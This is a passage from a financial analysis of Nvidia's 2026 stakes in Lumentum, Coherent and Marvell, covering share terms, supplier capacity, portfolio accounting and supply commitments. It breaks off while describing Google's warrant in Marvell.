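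Nvidia announced on 2 March that Lumentum would expand its American manufacturing with a new factory. Later that month, Lumentum named the site, a 240,000-square-foot plant in Greensboro, North Carolina, that it had bought from the chipmaker Qorvo, according to Semiconductor Today's *Lumentum to establish new US plant to manufacture indium phosphide lasers* (2026). The price was reportedly $18 million, less than 1% of Nvidia's investment, according to optics.org's *Lumentum to fabricate InP lasers at refurbished US fab* (2026).

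The low price reflects how much work remains. Qorvo's plant made gallium arsenide chips, and Lumentum has to convert it to indium phosphide on six-inch wafers. It expects to reuse many of the machines. Converge Digest's *Lumentum to Build North Carolina Fab for InP Lasers* names Nvidia as a customer of the plant and reports that Lumentum plans to spend hundreds of millions of dollars there over several years and to create or preserve more than 400 manufacturing jobs. An Nvidia executive attended the ribbon-cutting in April, and the plant's products will include the high-power lasers used in co-packaged optics (Converge Digest's *Lumentum Expands U.S. Photonics Manufacturing with North Carolina Facility* (2026)).

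The Greensboro plant will not relieve the shortage soon. In May, Hurlston expected its first revenue in about six quarters, or around the end of 2027. MarketBeat reported that the plant would open in early 2028, while Converge Digest reported that production would begin to ramp up in mid-2028. Burke wrote in March that the suppliers needed to raise laser output within 18 to 24 months to keep pace with Nvidia's next generation of GPUs. That period ends in March 2028, so most of the extra lasers will have to come from existing plants.

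Lumentum expected to ship over 50% more electro-absorption modulated lasers in the last quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. Its capital expenditure rose from $125 million in the quarter to March to $167 million in the quarter to June. Nvidia's $2 billion would pay for about three years of such spending at the June-quarter rate.

Lumentum still held most of the money at the end of March. Its cash and short-term investments had risen by $2.02 billion in the quarter, to $3.17 billion, mainly because of the share sale. They fell by $434 million in the following quarter. Semiconductor Today attributed most of the fall to debt conversions, which reduced Lumentum's borrowings by $1.1 billion. Nvidia's cash thus helped Lumentum deal with its debt as well as expand, although it can't be traced to specific uses.

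The demand Nvidia was preparing for is also some way off. Lumentum expected meaningful revenue from co-packaged optics lasers by the end of 2026. But demand for its most powerful laser chips should start to rise steeply only in the second half of 2027, and its leading customer should deploy them on a large scale in 2028, according to *Lumentum电话会*, 鲍's Chinese account of the August results call. If both timetables hold, Greensboro will open at about the time these lasers are needed in large numbers.

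### What Coherent has done since

Coherent is expanding its plant in Sherman, Texas, which makes indium phosphide devices on six-inch wafers. Anderson and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, attended the groundbreaking for the new building. Coherent announced a $50 million grant there under the CHIPS Act, the US law that subsidises domestic chipmaking, in addition to about $17 million of earlier state and local support. Anderson expected the site to support more than 550 direct jobs at full capacity.

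NVIDIA reported that Huang said Coherent had quadrupled its Sherman, Texas, line in a year. That is well above Coherent's target of doubling its total indium phosphide output by the end of September. Huang may have been referring to the Sherman line alone, or to the larger area of the new wafers. Coherent's target is the more useful measure of supply because it covers all the company's plants.

By November, Coherent was forecasting growth above 60% and its first $4 billion quarter by fiscal 2028, which ends in June 2028, according to Ehsan (2026) in *Coherent Now Sees Growth Above 60% and Its First $4 Billion Quarter*. Its revenue in the quarter to March 2026 was $1.81 billion, so it would have to more than double its quarterly sales in little over two years. Ehsan questioned whether Coherent's spending on capacity would pay off before its largest orders arrived. Coherent warns in its annual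 report that it may not earn the returns it expects from expanding capacity.

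## The Marvell stake of 31 March 2026

Four weeks after the two laser deals, Nvidia invested the same amount, $2 billion, in Marvell. Marvell designs chips and pays other firms to manufacture them, so unlike the laser companies, it had no factory to build. Some of its chips also let Nvidia's largest customers buy fewer GPUs.

### The price and size of the stake

Nvidia paid $2 billion in cash for 2,000,000 shares of Marvell convertible preferred stock, or $1,000 each. Marvell set the initial conversion price at about $91.8355 per common share, so each preferred share would convert into 10.889 common shares. The whole stake would convert into 21,778,000 common shares, the maximum given in the filing.

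Marvell expected an average of 899 million basic shares in the quarter to July 2026, according to Benzinga's *Full Transcript* of the company's May results call. Its finance chief attributed part of the recent increase in the share count to the Nvidia deal, so the figure may already include Nvidia's shares, but Nvidia's stake is about 2.4% either way. Nvidia got a smaller percentage of Marvell than the roughly 4% it got of Lumentum and of Coherent for the same money, because Marvell was worth more, about $83 billion at the conversion price.

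Marvell's filing does not compare the conversion price with the previous day's close or explain how the companies arrived at it. The price has four decimal places, so it looks more like the result of a formula, such as an average of recent market prices, than a negotiated number. Marvell's shares jumped after the announcement.

Nvidia paid about 10% more per share than the value placed on Marvell's stock in its purchase of Celestial AI, which closed in February 2026. Marvell paid $3.25 billion up front for Celestial, with $1 billion in cash and the rest in about 27 million shares, which values each share at about $83. But Marvell had agreed to the purchase in 2025, so the gap may just reflect a rise in its share price.

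The number of common shares can change. Under Marvell's *Certificate of Designation of Preferences, Rights and Limitations* (2026), a two-for-one stock split would double it, leaving Nvidia with the same fraction of the company. The certificate also refers to a second kind of adjustment in the purchase agreement, which Marvell did not attach to its filing. The word "maximum" suggests that this adjustment can only reduce the number.

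### What the shares let Nvidia do

As with the Lumentum shares, Nvidia cannot ask for its money back and has no extra claim in a liquidation. The conversion price of $91.84 is therefore effectively a purchase price, and Nvidia would gain or lose as much as an investor who had bought $2 billion of common stock at that price. Its stake would be worth about $1.1 billion if Marvell's common stock fell to $50, and about $3.3 billion if it rose to $150.

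Nvidia receives very little in dividends from Marvell. Marvell paid out $54 million in the quarter to early May, or about six cents a share. At that rate Nvidia would collect around $1.3 million a quarter on its $2 billion, so any worthwhile return has to come from a higher share price. The preferred stock also changed Marvell's accounts slightly. The company now calculates earnings per share by the "two-class method", which divides profit between common and preferred shareholders (Marvell, 2026).

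Nvidia's other rights match those it has at Lumentum. It has about 2.4% of Marvell's votes on most matters but none in the election of directors, and neither the filing nor the press release mentions a board seat.

As at Lumentum, Nvidia must wait for any antitrust clearance before converting preferred shares it plans to keep into common stock, but shares it sells to an outside buyer convert automatically. A broker's note that Nvidia has placed a sell order counts as proof of a sale. If the shares go unsold for two business days, they turn back into preferred stock. Unless the purchase agreement restricts sales, Nvidia could therefore sell on the stock exchange without ever having the right to vote for directors for more than a couple of days.

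Marvell's charter already allowed for 8 million preferred shares, so it could create the new class without a shareholder vote. A board committee approved the class on 30 March, and the sale closed the next day.

### What each company contributes

The joint press release that Marvell (2026) filed with the terms describes work in three areas. Marvell's chief executive, Matt Murphy, gave more detail on the May call.

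| Area | Marvell | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| Racks with custom chips | Custom accelerators, and networking chips that work with NVLink | General-purpose processors, network cards, NVLink, Spectrum-X switches and rack systems |
| Optical links | Signal processors, amplifiers and silicon photonics | Joint development of silicon photonics |
| Mobile networks | Octeon processors for base stations | GPUs and the Aerial platform for 5G and 6G |

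Marvell had already announced in May 2025 that it would offer NVLink Fusion to its custom-chip customers. SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia invests $2B in Marvell as part of new interconnect partnership* (2026) describes the main component of NVLink Fusion as a chiplet, a small piece of silicon that a customer builds into its own processor so that the processor can communicate over NVLink. The 2026 agreement extended the partnership to Marvell's networking chips, optics and mobile networks, and added Nvidia's $2 billion investment.

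Murphy said Marvell has long supplied signal processors, amplifiers and the driver chips that control modulators for optics. Nvidia and Marvell will work together on silicon photonics, which Murphy expects to be important for links inside the rack. Nvidia's stakes in Lumentum, Coherent and Marvell gave it part ownership of companies that together make most of the components in an optical connection.

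The mobile-network work looks partly defensive for Marvell. Nokia has a contract to use Marvell's custom silicon until the mid-2030s, but has been moving towards general-purpose hardware since receiving an investment from Nvidia. IEEE ComSoc suggests that Nokia could shift its most demanding antenna processing to Nvidia GPUs and gradually stop using custom chips. Samsung also uses Marvell silicon in some base-station equipment, and one of its executives said the move to software on standard servers was only a "matter of time".

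Marvell plans to adapt its Octeon processors to work directly with Nvidia's GPUs, so that a telephone company can run its radio network and AI applications on the same hardware. If this works, Marvell may keep a place in equipment where Nvidia would otherwise displace it.

### Why there was no purchase commitment

Nvidia and Marvell announced no purchase commitment or capacity rights. Nvidia had announced both with Lumentum and Coherent four weeks earlier, and guaranteed orders would have been good news for Marvell's shareholders. Marvell therefore probably received no large commitment, although the unpublished purchase agreement could contain smaller ones.

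Capacity rights would probably have been worth less to Nvidia in the Marvell deal than in those with Lumentum and Coherent. Lumentum and Coherent own the factories that limit the supply of lasers, while Marvell has to reserve production at other companies. In May, Marvell expected to pay suppliers about $1 billion in advance during the financial year to secure capacity, and to deduct the money from later purchases. Nvidia is a far bigger buyer and can make such arrangements itself.

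Nvidia made no purchase commitment to Marvell, so Marvell received a one-time $2 billion but no assured revenue. Every sale of a custom chip that uses NVLink depends on a third company, usually a cloud provider, choosing that design. Unlike Marvell's shareholders, Lumentum's could count on a certain level of orders from Nvidia, even without knowing the amount.

Circular financing is also a poor description of this deal, because Marvell announced no plan to spend the money on Nvidia's products. Tom's Hardware's *Why Nvidia just poured $2 billion into AI ASIC competitor Marvell* contrasts the deal with Nvidia's CoreWeave investment, which helped a customer buy more GPUs, whereas the Marvell stake supported a company that designs alternatives to GPUs.

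### How Nvidia can earn money from rival chips

Amazon is Marvell's largest custom-chip customer, and Marvell helps it develop the Trainium accelerators. According to Tom's Hardware, Marvell also helps develop Microsoft's Maia accelerator and possibly Google's Axion, a general-purpose processor. In August 2026 Marvell agreed to develop more custom chips for use with Google's TPUs, as Evertiq's *Marvell and Google expand custom silicon partnership* (2026) reported.

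Every accelerator these companies design for themselves can replace an Nvidia GPU. Nvidia could not have stopped them by keeping its distance from Marvell, because a determined customer could go to Broadcom, MediaTek or the Taiwanese design house Alchip, which also develop custom chips. Nvidia's realistic choice was whether racks with custom chips would contain some of its products or none.

If a cloud company asks Marvell to design an accelerator, connects the chips over UALink or Ethernet, and buys the other parts elsewhere, Nvidia earns nothing from the rack. If the company uses NVLink Fusion, the programme requires it to buy one Nvidia product. It will probably buy more, because Nvidia designed the rest of the system around its own processors, network cards and switches. Nvidia also decides who gets a licence to use NVLink in a chip.

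Nvidia's income from such a rack could vary widely, since a single processor or switch satisfies the rule. Networking brought in about a fifth of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the quarter to April 2026. At the upper end, a customer that replaced Nvidia's GPUs but kept all its networking might therefore spend roughly a fifth as much with Nvidia as before, or somewhat more if it also bought Nvidia's general-purpose processors.

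The shares add very little to this. Marvell aims for more than $10 billion of custom-chip revenue in the year to January 2029. Even if its operating margin on $10 billion were 40%, the top of its target range for the whole company, Nvidia's 2.4% share of that profit would be less than $100 million a year. Nvidia took in that much revenue in under three hours in the spring of 2026. A rise in Marvell's share price could be worth far more than that, but the stake cannot make up for a large loss of GPU sales.

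IEEE ComSoc argues that the $2 billion stake gives Nvidia a reason to promote Marvell to customers ahead of MediaTek and Alchip, which also take part in NVLink Fusion. But $2 billion is a small sum for Nvidia, so the stake alone is not a strong reason. Nvidia also gave Marvell its own announcement and a broader partnership, and this is better evidence that it prefers Marvell, because most other NVLink Fusion partners got neither.

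### Marvell's place between NVLink and UALink

Marvell was one of the few large chip companies that backed both NVLink and UALink before Nvidia invested, and it continued to back both afterward. On the May call, Murphy said Marvell would support NVLink, UALink and ESUN, a version of Ethernet for the same short connections. Marvell is designing its own switches for UALink and ESUN but relies on the partnership for NVLink. It expected to have a 115-terabit-per-second UALink switch in the second half of 2026, according to Converge Digest.

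Marvell has good reason to support every standard because it has few potential customers. Dave Lazovsky, who runs its data-centre networking business, told an industry conference that about four companies make up more than 75% of the market for data-centre infrastructure. According to 张 (2026) in *AI基础设施撞上“墙”！*, he described three approaches to linking accelerators: some companies prefer Ethernet, others use UALink, and one is installing a network entirely of its own design. He did not include NVLink Fusion. If Marvell backed only one standard, it could lose a customer worth billions of dollars.

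Lazovsky considered UALink more efficient than Ethernet and compared it to NVLink. UALink and NVLink both let one chip read and write another's memory directly, without first wrapping the data in network packets. UALink's first specification allows up to 1,024 linked accelerators, compared with 72 in Nvidia's current racks. But when Nvidia invested, no manufacturer had shipped UALink in production hardware, while NVLink was already in wide use.

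Marvell can spend the $2 billion as it likes, including on switches for UALink, a competing standard. That is a drawback for Nvidia, but demanding that Marvell leave UALink would probably have been worse. Cloud companies that design their own chips do so partly to depend less on Nvidia, and they might have responded by taking their work to Broadcom. As long as Marvell stays neutral, it can offer NVLink as one option to customers who would hesitate to discuss their chip plans with Nvidia.

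### Marvell's position before the deal

Marvell had $2.64 billion in cash at the end of January 2026. Marvell (2026) reported that it completed the Celestial AI purchase two days later, using $1 billion of that cash. Nvidia's $2 billion payment at the end of March therefore more than doubled what remained, not counting the cash Marvell earned in between.

Nvidia's cash made the prepayments to suppliers easier, but Marvell could have managed without it. Marvell's operations generated a record $639 million in the quarter to early May, and it spent $200 million buying back shares. At the end of that quarter it had $4.96 billion of debt, equal to 1.44 times its annual earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation. After subtracting its cash, the ratio was 0.32. Without Nvidia's $2 billion, that ratio would have been about 0.9, which is still modest.

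The partnership may have mattered more, especially for Celestial, which could cost Marvell up to $5.5 billion. Marvell expected no revenue from Celestial until the second half of 2027. Sales would then have to reach an annual rate of $500 million by January 2028 and $1 billion a year later. IEEE ComSoc thought NVLink Fusion could help Celestial's sales grow, since the new agreement covers optical links and silicon photonics.

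Investors were more worried about custom chips. Some feared that Alchip would take much of Marvell's work for Amazon, which made Marvell's share price swing sharply. According to IEEE ComSoc, Marvell's last results before the Nvidia deal had eased these fears.

Marvell's forecasts explain some of the doubt. On a call in late 2025, an analyst asked whether expected custom-chip growth of 20% for the next financial year was too cautious. Management called it a solid base estimate that relied mainly on existing large customers, according to StatementDog's *邁威爾科技 (MRVL) 2026 Q3 法說會逐字稿*. By May 2026 Marvell still expected custom chips to grow only a little over 20%, against about 40% for the whole company and more than 70% for its optical and other connection products. These forecasts for the year to January 2027 conflict with Tom's Hardware's description of custom chips as Marvell's fastest-growing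 business.

Marvell was also losing ground to competitors. Counterpoint, a research firm cited by Tom's Hardware, expected total shipments of custom AI server chips to triple between 2024 and 2027 while Marvell's doubled, which would reduce Marvell's market share by a third. Counterpoint expected Broadcom to hold 60% of the design business by 2027.

Murphy expected custom-chip revenue to more than double in the following year and then pass $10 billion in the year to January 2029. About a third of the first year's growth depends on one new accelerator for a large customer that Marvell did not name. Vivek Arya, a Bank of America analyst, pointed out how steep the second year's increase would be, from a little over $4 billion to $10 billion.

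Murphy replied that these forecasts relied only on designs Marvell had already won, many of them by the summer of 2025. That makes the forecasts more credible, but it also means they depend little on the Nvidia partnership, so reaching the target would not by itself show that Nvidia's investment worked.

### What the partnership has produced

In May, Murphy said both teams were "off to the races" but announced no joint product. Marvell was discussing switches for use inside racks with several large customers, and it thought each project could bring in billions of dollars over its lifetime. It did not reveal how many of the projects involved NVLink. Most of this revenue was not yet in its forecasts, according to Converge Digest's *Marvell Posts Record $2.418B Quarter*.

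In June, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, joined Marvell's presentation at Computex, the Taiwanese technology fair. He called Marvell "the next trillion dollar company" and explained how cloud companies could combine custom chips with Nvidia's hardware, according to ServeTheHome's *Marvell Computex 2026 Keynote Live Coverage* (2026). He said he would also be happy for them to buy only from Nvidia.

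The new products at the event had little to do with NVLink. Semicon Alpha lists an Ethernet switch, a switch with co-packaged optics and an optical device for longer distances. The only Nvidia items on the list are the investment and partnership that the companies announced in March.

Marvell's revenue for the quarter to October 2026 was $3.155 billion, 52% higher than a year earlier, according to the company's announcement, carried in TechPowerUp's *Marvell Technology Reports Q3 2027 Financial Results*. Marvell forecast $3.9 billion for the following quarter, up from the roughly $3 billion it had expected before the Nvidia deal.

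Marvell attributed its growth to demand across its data-centre products and named no NVLink Fusion product or customer in its announcement, so Nvidia should not be credited with that $900 million. Marvell raised its forecasts in May mainly because of higher sales of optical and other connection products, which customers mostly use to link racks to one another. Nvidia may well buy some of these parts, directly or through transceiver makers, but it was doing so before it invested.

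It is also too early to call the partnership a failure. Murphy said a custom chip typically takes about two years to go from design win to revenue. If a cloud company had chosen a Marvell chip with NVLink in April 2026, significant revenue from it would start around spring 2028. Futurum counts 18 designs in Marvell's pipeline of accelerators and related chips and suggests watching how soon they bring in revenue. Marvell has not disclosed how many of them will use NVLink.

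Optical links inside the rack could produce results sooner. By May, a large cloud company had chosen Celestial's technology to connect its next generation of accelerators, and Marvell was preparing to mass-produce the first version. Marvell did not name the customer or the standard its chips will use, so the order could help either NVLink or one of its rivals.

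## Later supplier deals and the stakes in Nvidia's accounts

Nvidia kept making deals with suppliers after March 2026. The largest group of deals it announced came in November and consisted of long-term supply agreements. Nvidia also made large commitments to customers, mainly guarantees and contracts to rent computing capacity, but its commitments to suppliers were larger.

### New agreements with suppliers and partners

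In the quarter to July 2026, Nvidia agreed to develop next-generation memory with the Korean chipmaker SK hynix, according to its August results (NVIDIA, 2026). Under agreements Nvidia announced on 17 November, Kinsus and Samsung Electro-Mechanics will supply more substrates, the layered boards that connect a chip's tiny contacts to the larger ones on a circuit board. Amkor and Siliconware Precision Industries will add packaging capacity. Nvidia's results release, reprinted in TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Reports Q3 2026 Earnings of $115.8 Billion*, also lists IBIDEN, Unimicron and King Yuan Electronics as suppliers.

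Kinsus plans to expand the substrate capacity it dedicates to Nvidia by more than 3.5 times at its campus in Taoyuan, Taiwan. It expects production to begin in the second half of 2027 and aims to finish the expansion in the third quarter of 2028. Lumentum needs about as long to convert its Greensboro plant.

Nvidia presented the Kinsus deal as a supply agreement, not an investment. The deal gives Nvidia a firmer claim on output than the laser deals do, because Kinsus is setting capacity aside rather than promising access to it, as Lumentum and Coherent did. Nvidia therefore doesn't always need to buy shares to secure a scarce part. It may have put $4 billion into the laser makers more to help them finance expansion, or to share in their growth, than to get access to their lasers.

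Nvidia also deepened its partnership with MediaTek, which competes with Marvell in custom chips. They will use NVLink Fusion to connect MediaTek's custom accelerators to Nvidia's rack systems, and work together on cars and local computing. This weakens the argument that Nvidia's stake gives it a reason to promote Marvell ahead of MediaTek. Even if Nvidia does favour Marvell, it still wants customers to have a second way to put NVLink in their own chips.

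Nvidia and Cisco are planning a new format for optical modules that would carry more data in less space and use less power. Nvidia's Spectrum-6 switches work with both pluggable and co-packaged optics. Nvidia evidently does not expect co-packaged optics to replace separate modules soon, which is good for Marvell's sales of signal processors.

The table adds these companies to the earlier grouping of customers, suppliers and partners.

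| Company | Group | What Nvidia agreed or announced |
|---|---|---|
| SK hynix | Supplier | Develop next-generation memory together |
| Kinsus, Samsung Electro-Mechanics | Suppliers | Buy more substrates under long-term agreements |
| Amkor, Siliconware Precision Industries | Suppliers | Expand advanced packaging capacity |
| MediaTek | Partner | Connect custom accelerators through NVLink Fusion |
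| Cisco | Partner and network rival | Design a new type of optical module |
| Hugging Face | Partner | Buy the whole company, which runs a platform for sharing AI models |
| OpenAI | Customer | Guarantee part of its lease and power payments in Ohio |
| Selected AI cloud companies | Customers | Rent capacity that they cannot sell to others |

### Guarantees and rental agreements for customers

In August 2026 Nvidia agreed to guarantee payments on data centres that SB Energy is building in Ohio for OpenAI. The guarantees cover leases for about 4.25 gigawatts of computing equipment and could cost Nvidia up to $105 billion, according to its quarterly report for the period to July. Nvidia would have to pay only after certain defaults by OpenAI. Its exposure grows as the data centres open in nine phases, starting in the year to January 2029, and falls as OpenAI pays its rent.

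In return, the site will use only Nvidia's AI systems, with limited exceptions. Nvidia did not get exclusive rights from Lumentum, Coherent or Marvell. Its maximum exposure in this deal is more than 17 times the combined cost of its stakes in those three companies.

Nvidia also began promising to rent computing capacity from some of the cloud companies that buy its systems. These agreements usually last six years and totaled $36 billion at the end of July. A cloud company can sell the capacity to someone else at a better price, which reduces what Nvidia owes. But if other customers don't rent the capacity, Nvidia has to pay for the use of systems it has already sold. These agreements are much closer to circular financing than buying shares in a laser maker is.

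Nvidia hopes to use outside money for other projects. It signed preliminary agreements with six financial firms, including BlackRock, Goldman Sachs and KKR, to raise more than $500 billion for AI data centres over time. Nvidia could choose to cover part of the loss on some projects if the equipment is worth less than expected.

### Warrants as another way to gain from a partner's shares

In the July quarter, Nvidia also received warrants from listed companies. A warrant gives its holder the right to buy shares at a set price until a certain date. The holder can buy at a discount if the share price rises above the set price, or let the warrant expire if it does not.

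These warrants last three to five years. Their notional value, a measure of the amount of stock they cover, was $4.8 billion, but Nvidia valued the warrants themselves at $824 million. It has put off recording most of their initial value as a benefit, which suggests that the companies granted the warrants as part of wider business agreements instead of selling them for cash.

Nvidia did not name the companies. It also had a $1 billion equity forward (a contract to trade shares later on terms fixed in advance) with another unnamed party. Warrants let Nvidia benefit from a partner's growth without investing $2 billion upfront, but a partner that needs money for a factory receives none until Nvidia exercises the warrants.

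### How large the portfolio has become

Nvidia spent $42.4 billion on equity securities in the six months to 26 July 2026, up from $1.2 billion in the same period of 2025 and more than the $39.0 billion it spent buying back its own shares. The January figures below come from Nvidia's annual accounts, and the April figures come from its published balance sheet for that quarter.

| | 25 January 2026 | 26 April 2026 | 26 July 2026 |
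|---|---|---|---|
| Marketable equity securities | $12.9 billion | $30.2 billion | $42.8 billion |
| Non-marketable securities | $22.3 billion | $43.4 billion | $51.2 billion |

Nvidia held another $5.0 billion of restricted listed shares under "other assets" in July. This brought its equity investments to $99 billion, or 31% of its total assets, up from 19% in January.

Nvidia paid $6 billion for the three stakes, about 14% of what it spent on equity in those six months. That sum equals about 6% of the portfolio's July value, although the stakes' own value may have changed by then.

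Most of the money went to private companies. Nvidia's net additions to its stakes in them came to $31.0 billion, with $17.9 billion in the April quarter and $13.1 billion in the July quarter. Neither quarter's total reached the $30 billion that Nvidia promised OpenAI in February, so Nvidia probably paid in instalments.

Excluding private additions, Nvidia's purchases totalled $11.4 billion, covering listed companies and infrastructure financiers (firms that fund data centres). The three stakes account for about half of that. They are small compared with Nvidia's investments in AI developers, but were among its main purchases of listed shares in this period.

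Nvidia's listed portfolio also grew because companies it already owned shares in began trading publicly. Mainly for this reason, Nvidia moved $12.3 billion out of its private holdings in the July quarter, when its marketable equity rose by $12.5 billion. It also sold $7.2 billion of equity securities, which it did not name.

In June, Nvidia borrowed $25 billion for general corporate purposes, which raised its debt from $8.5 billion in January to $33.4 billion. Its operations generated $74.4 billion in the six months, so it did not need the loan to buy the three stakes. But it was now spending heavily, including on buybacks, shares in other companies and a much larger dividend.

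### How Nvidia values different kinds of shares

Nvidia paid the same amount for each of the three March stakes, but they fall into two accounting categories. Coherent's common stock has a stock exchange price, while Lumentum's and Marvell's preferred stock does not trade, so Nvidia has to work out its value from other prices.

| Type of holding | Value on 26 July 2026 | How Nvidia values it |
|---|---|---|
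| Common stock in listed companies | $36.9 billion | Uses the market price |
| Convertible preferred stock and some warrants in listed companies | $10.8 billion | Works from related market prices |
| Shares in private companies | $47.9 billion | Starts from cost and adjusts when a similar share changes hands |
| Stakes in infrastructure financiers | $3.3 billion | Starts from cost and adds its share of profits or losses |

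Accountants call the first method Level 1 and the second Level 2. The difference matters little for Marvell and Lumentum, because their preferred shares convert into a known number of common shares. Marvell's convert into about 21.8 million, so each $10 rise in its share price should add roughly $218 million to the value of Nvidia's stake. A $10 rise in Lumentum's price should add about $29 million.

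Nvidia had no Level 2 shares in listed companies in January, before the Lumentum and Marvell deals. The July figure also includes other companies' securities, so it cannot be used as a value for the two stakes.

Private shares are harder to value. If Nvidia buys a stake for $10 billion and other investors later pay 50% more for similar shares, Nvidia records a gain of about $5 billion. Between funding rounds, the recorded value may not change for months, even if investors have become much less optimistic. Nvidia values more than half of its portfolio with methods like this. Coherent's shares are publicly traded, so a fall in their price shows up in Nvidia's next quarterly accounts.

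Nvidia also can't always sell its shares immediately, even when they have a market price. At the end of July, short-term sale restrictions covered $36.9 billion of its holdings in listed companies, more than three-quarters of the total.

### Why net income can exceed operating income

Operating income is a company's sales minus the costs of running the business. Nvidia calculates net income by adding interest income and investment gains to operating income, then subtracting interest costs and tax. If listed shares that Nvidia owns rise in value, accounting rules count the increase, called an unrealized gain, as income even if Nvidia has not sold the shares.

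| | Quarter to April 2026 | Quarter to July 2026 | Six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating income | $53.5 billion | $63.7 billion | $117.3 billion |
| Gains on equity securities | $15.9 billion | $7.8 billion | $23.7 billion |
| Income tax | $11.6 billion | $11.8 billion | $23.4 billion |
| Net income | $58.3 billion | $59.7 billion | $118.0 billion |
| Adjusted net income | $45.5 billion | $54.0 billion | $99.5 billion |

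Nvidia's net income was almost $5 billion higher than its operating income in the April quarter because its gains on shares exceeded its whole tax bill. Tax normally makes net income the lower of the two, and it was lower again in the July quarter, when the gains were smaller. Over the six months, net income was still slightly higher than operating income.

Of the $23.7 billion, about $12.5 billion came from listed shares that Nvidia still owned in July and $7.5 billion from higher valuations of private companies. Most of the rest probably came from shares it had sold. Nvidia does not give separate figures for Lumentum, Coherent or Marvell. A 50% rise in the value of one $2 billion stake would add $1 billion to Nvidia's pre-tax income and about three cents to its earnings per share.

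Investment gains can make it harder to see how Nvidia's chip business is doing. From the April quarter to the July quarter, Nvidia's revenue rose 18% and its operating income 19%, but its net income rose only 2%. Nvidia sold more chips at about the same margin, but net income grew more slowly because its shares in other companies gained less than in the previous quarter.

Nvidia's adjusted earnings leave out gains and losses on equity securities, along with some acquisition costs and smaller items. Nvidia says this makes its results easier to compare with earlier periods. Adjusted earnings per share rose 130% from the first half of the previous financial year, compared with 164% before the adjustments. The adjusted figure is the better guide to Nvidia's sales of chips and systems, but it doesn't measure how well the company invests.

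The gap between Nvidia's reported and adjusted earnings then almost disappeared. In the April quarter, Nvidia reported earnings of $2.39 a share, or $1.87 after adjustments, a difference of 52 cents. The difference fell to 24 cents in the July quarter and 2 cents in the October quarter, when Nvidia reported $2.70 a share, or $2.68 after adjustments. With about 24 billion shares, 2 cents amounts to roughly $500 million after tax, so equity gains were probably close to $1 billion before tax and the other adjustments. Operating income was $77.5 billion and net income was $65.3 billion, so almost all of Nvidia's profit that quarter came from its main business.

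### Why only Coherent appeared on Form 13F

Nvidia's first Form 13F after the March deals listed its Coherent shares but not its stakes in Lumentum or Marvell. Investors have to report only securities on the US Securities and Exchange Commission's official list, mostly shares that trade on American exchanges. Coherent's common stock is on that list, but the preferred stock that Lumentum and Marvell created for Nvidia has never traded, so Nvidia does not have to report it.

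The form therefore gives a very incomplete picture of Nvidia's investments. For the July portfolio, it would cover at most about $37 billion of common stock out of $99 billion, and would leave out OpenAI and Anthropic as well as Lumentum and Marvell.

If Nvidia converted its preferred shares and kept the common stock, its next filing would list about 2.9 million Lumentum shares and 21.8 million Marvell shares. But the preferred shares convert automatically when Nvidia sells them to an outside buyer, so it could sell a whole stake between two filing dates without listing it.

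Nvidia's quarterly accounts show that it still owned convertible preferred stock in listed companies on 26 July 2026, so it had not converted or sold all of its preferred shares by then. The accounts don't identify the companies.

### How much Nvidia has promised its suppliers

Nvidia's promises to buy goods and reserve capacity are far larger than its investments in suppliers. *Q4FY26 CFO Commentary* puts Nvidia's supply-related commitments at $95.2 billion in January 2026. They rose to $119 billion in April and $279 billion in July. The $160 billion increase from April to July was about 40 times what Nvidia had paid for its shares in Lumentum and Coherent.

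*Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026) reported commitments of $390 billion in November, and a total of $540 billion to suppliers and customers. The $390 billion is probably for supply commitments. The remaining $150 billion is close to the $144.5 billion in guarantees and cloud rental agreements that Nvidia had disclosed in August.

Most of the July total was for memory and manufacturing capacity. Lasers are a small part of what Nvidia buys, although a shortage of them can delay a whole data centre. Nvidia did not publish a separate figure for lasers, but even a hypothetical $10 billion commitment to each of Lumentum and Coherent would have made up only about 7% of the total.

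Nvidia can cancel, delay or change some of these commitments before it places firm orders, sometimes at a cost. In other cases it may have to pay for parts it no longer needs. It set aside $501 million for such excess purchases in the first half of the financial year, down from $3.1 billion a year earlier, when US export limits had left it with chips made for China.

Kerravala (2026) reported in *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* that Nvidia's supply agreements run to the end of the decade. But as of July, 96% of the money was due by January 2029 and only $12 billion after that. Unless the newer agreements changed this, suppliers building plants that open in 2028 are much less certain of orders in the years when they will need to recover the cost.

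### Nvidia's policy on supporting suppliers

In November 2026 Nvidia's management said supporting suppliers was a priority for its cash. This could include paying them in advance to help them expand, according to AlphaSense's *NVIDIA Corp Earnings*, a summary of the results call. Management also mentioned selected investments, as well as financing or guarantees for customers. It planned to return any remaining cash to shareholders.

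A prepayment may suit both companies better than a share purchase if the supplier's shares are expensive or its owners do not want to sell more of the business. A prepayment also ties the money to deliveries, whereas Marvell could spend Nvidia's $2 billion on anything.

The resignation of Jensen Huang, who was chief executive at the time of the March deals, was announced on 12 November. Finance chief Colette Kress took over temporarily while keeping her existing role, and said Nvidia's commitment to its partners would not change. Kerravala thought the company had shown that it could carry out its existing plans without Huang, but had not shown who would decide on new ones. A future chief executive could easily stop buying stakes, but Nvidia would still be bound by its supply agreements.

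Nvidia's share buybacks could matter more. In October it had $227 billion of approved buybacks left and intended to complete them by January 2028, which would require about $45 billion a quarter, twice what it spent in the October quarter. Another $2 billion stake would make little difference to that plan. But if suppliers asked for 10% in advance on $390 billion of orders, Nvidia would need $39 billion, more than six times what it paid for its Lumentum, Coherent and Marvell shares combined.

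## Google's warrant and Marvell's agreement to buy Lumentum

Two agreements in 2026 changed Nvidia's position at Marvell. On 18 August, Marvell issued Google a warrant to buy its shares. Google's TPUs are among the main alternatives to Nvidia's GPUs. On 2 November, Marvell agreed to buy Lumentum. If the merger goes through, Marvell, which helps design chips that compete with Nvidia's, will own one of Nvidia's main laser suppliers.

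### How Google earns its shares

The warrant accompanies a commercial agreement that Google and Marvell signed on 29 July. Marvell will develop custom chips for use alongside Google's TPUs, including inference accelerators (chips that run trained models), storage and network controllers, and chips that manage memory or do calculations close to it. The warrant lets Google buy up to 58,970,907 Marvell shares at $206.58 each until 18 August 2033, according to Marvell.

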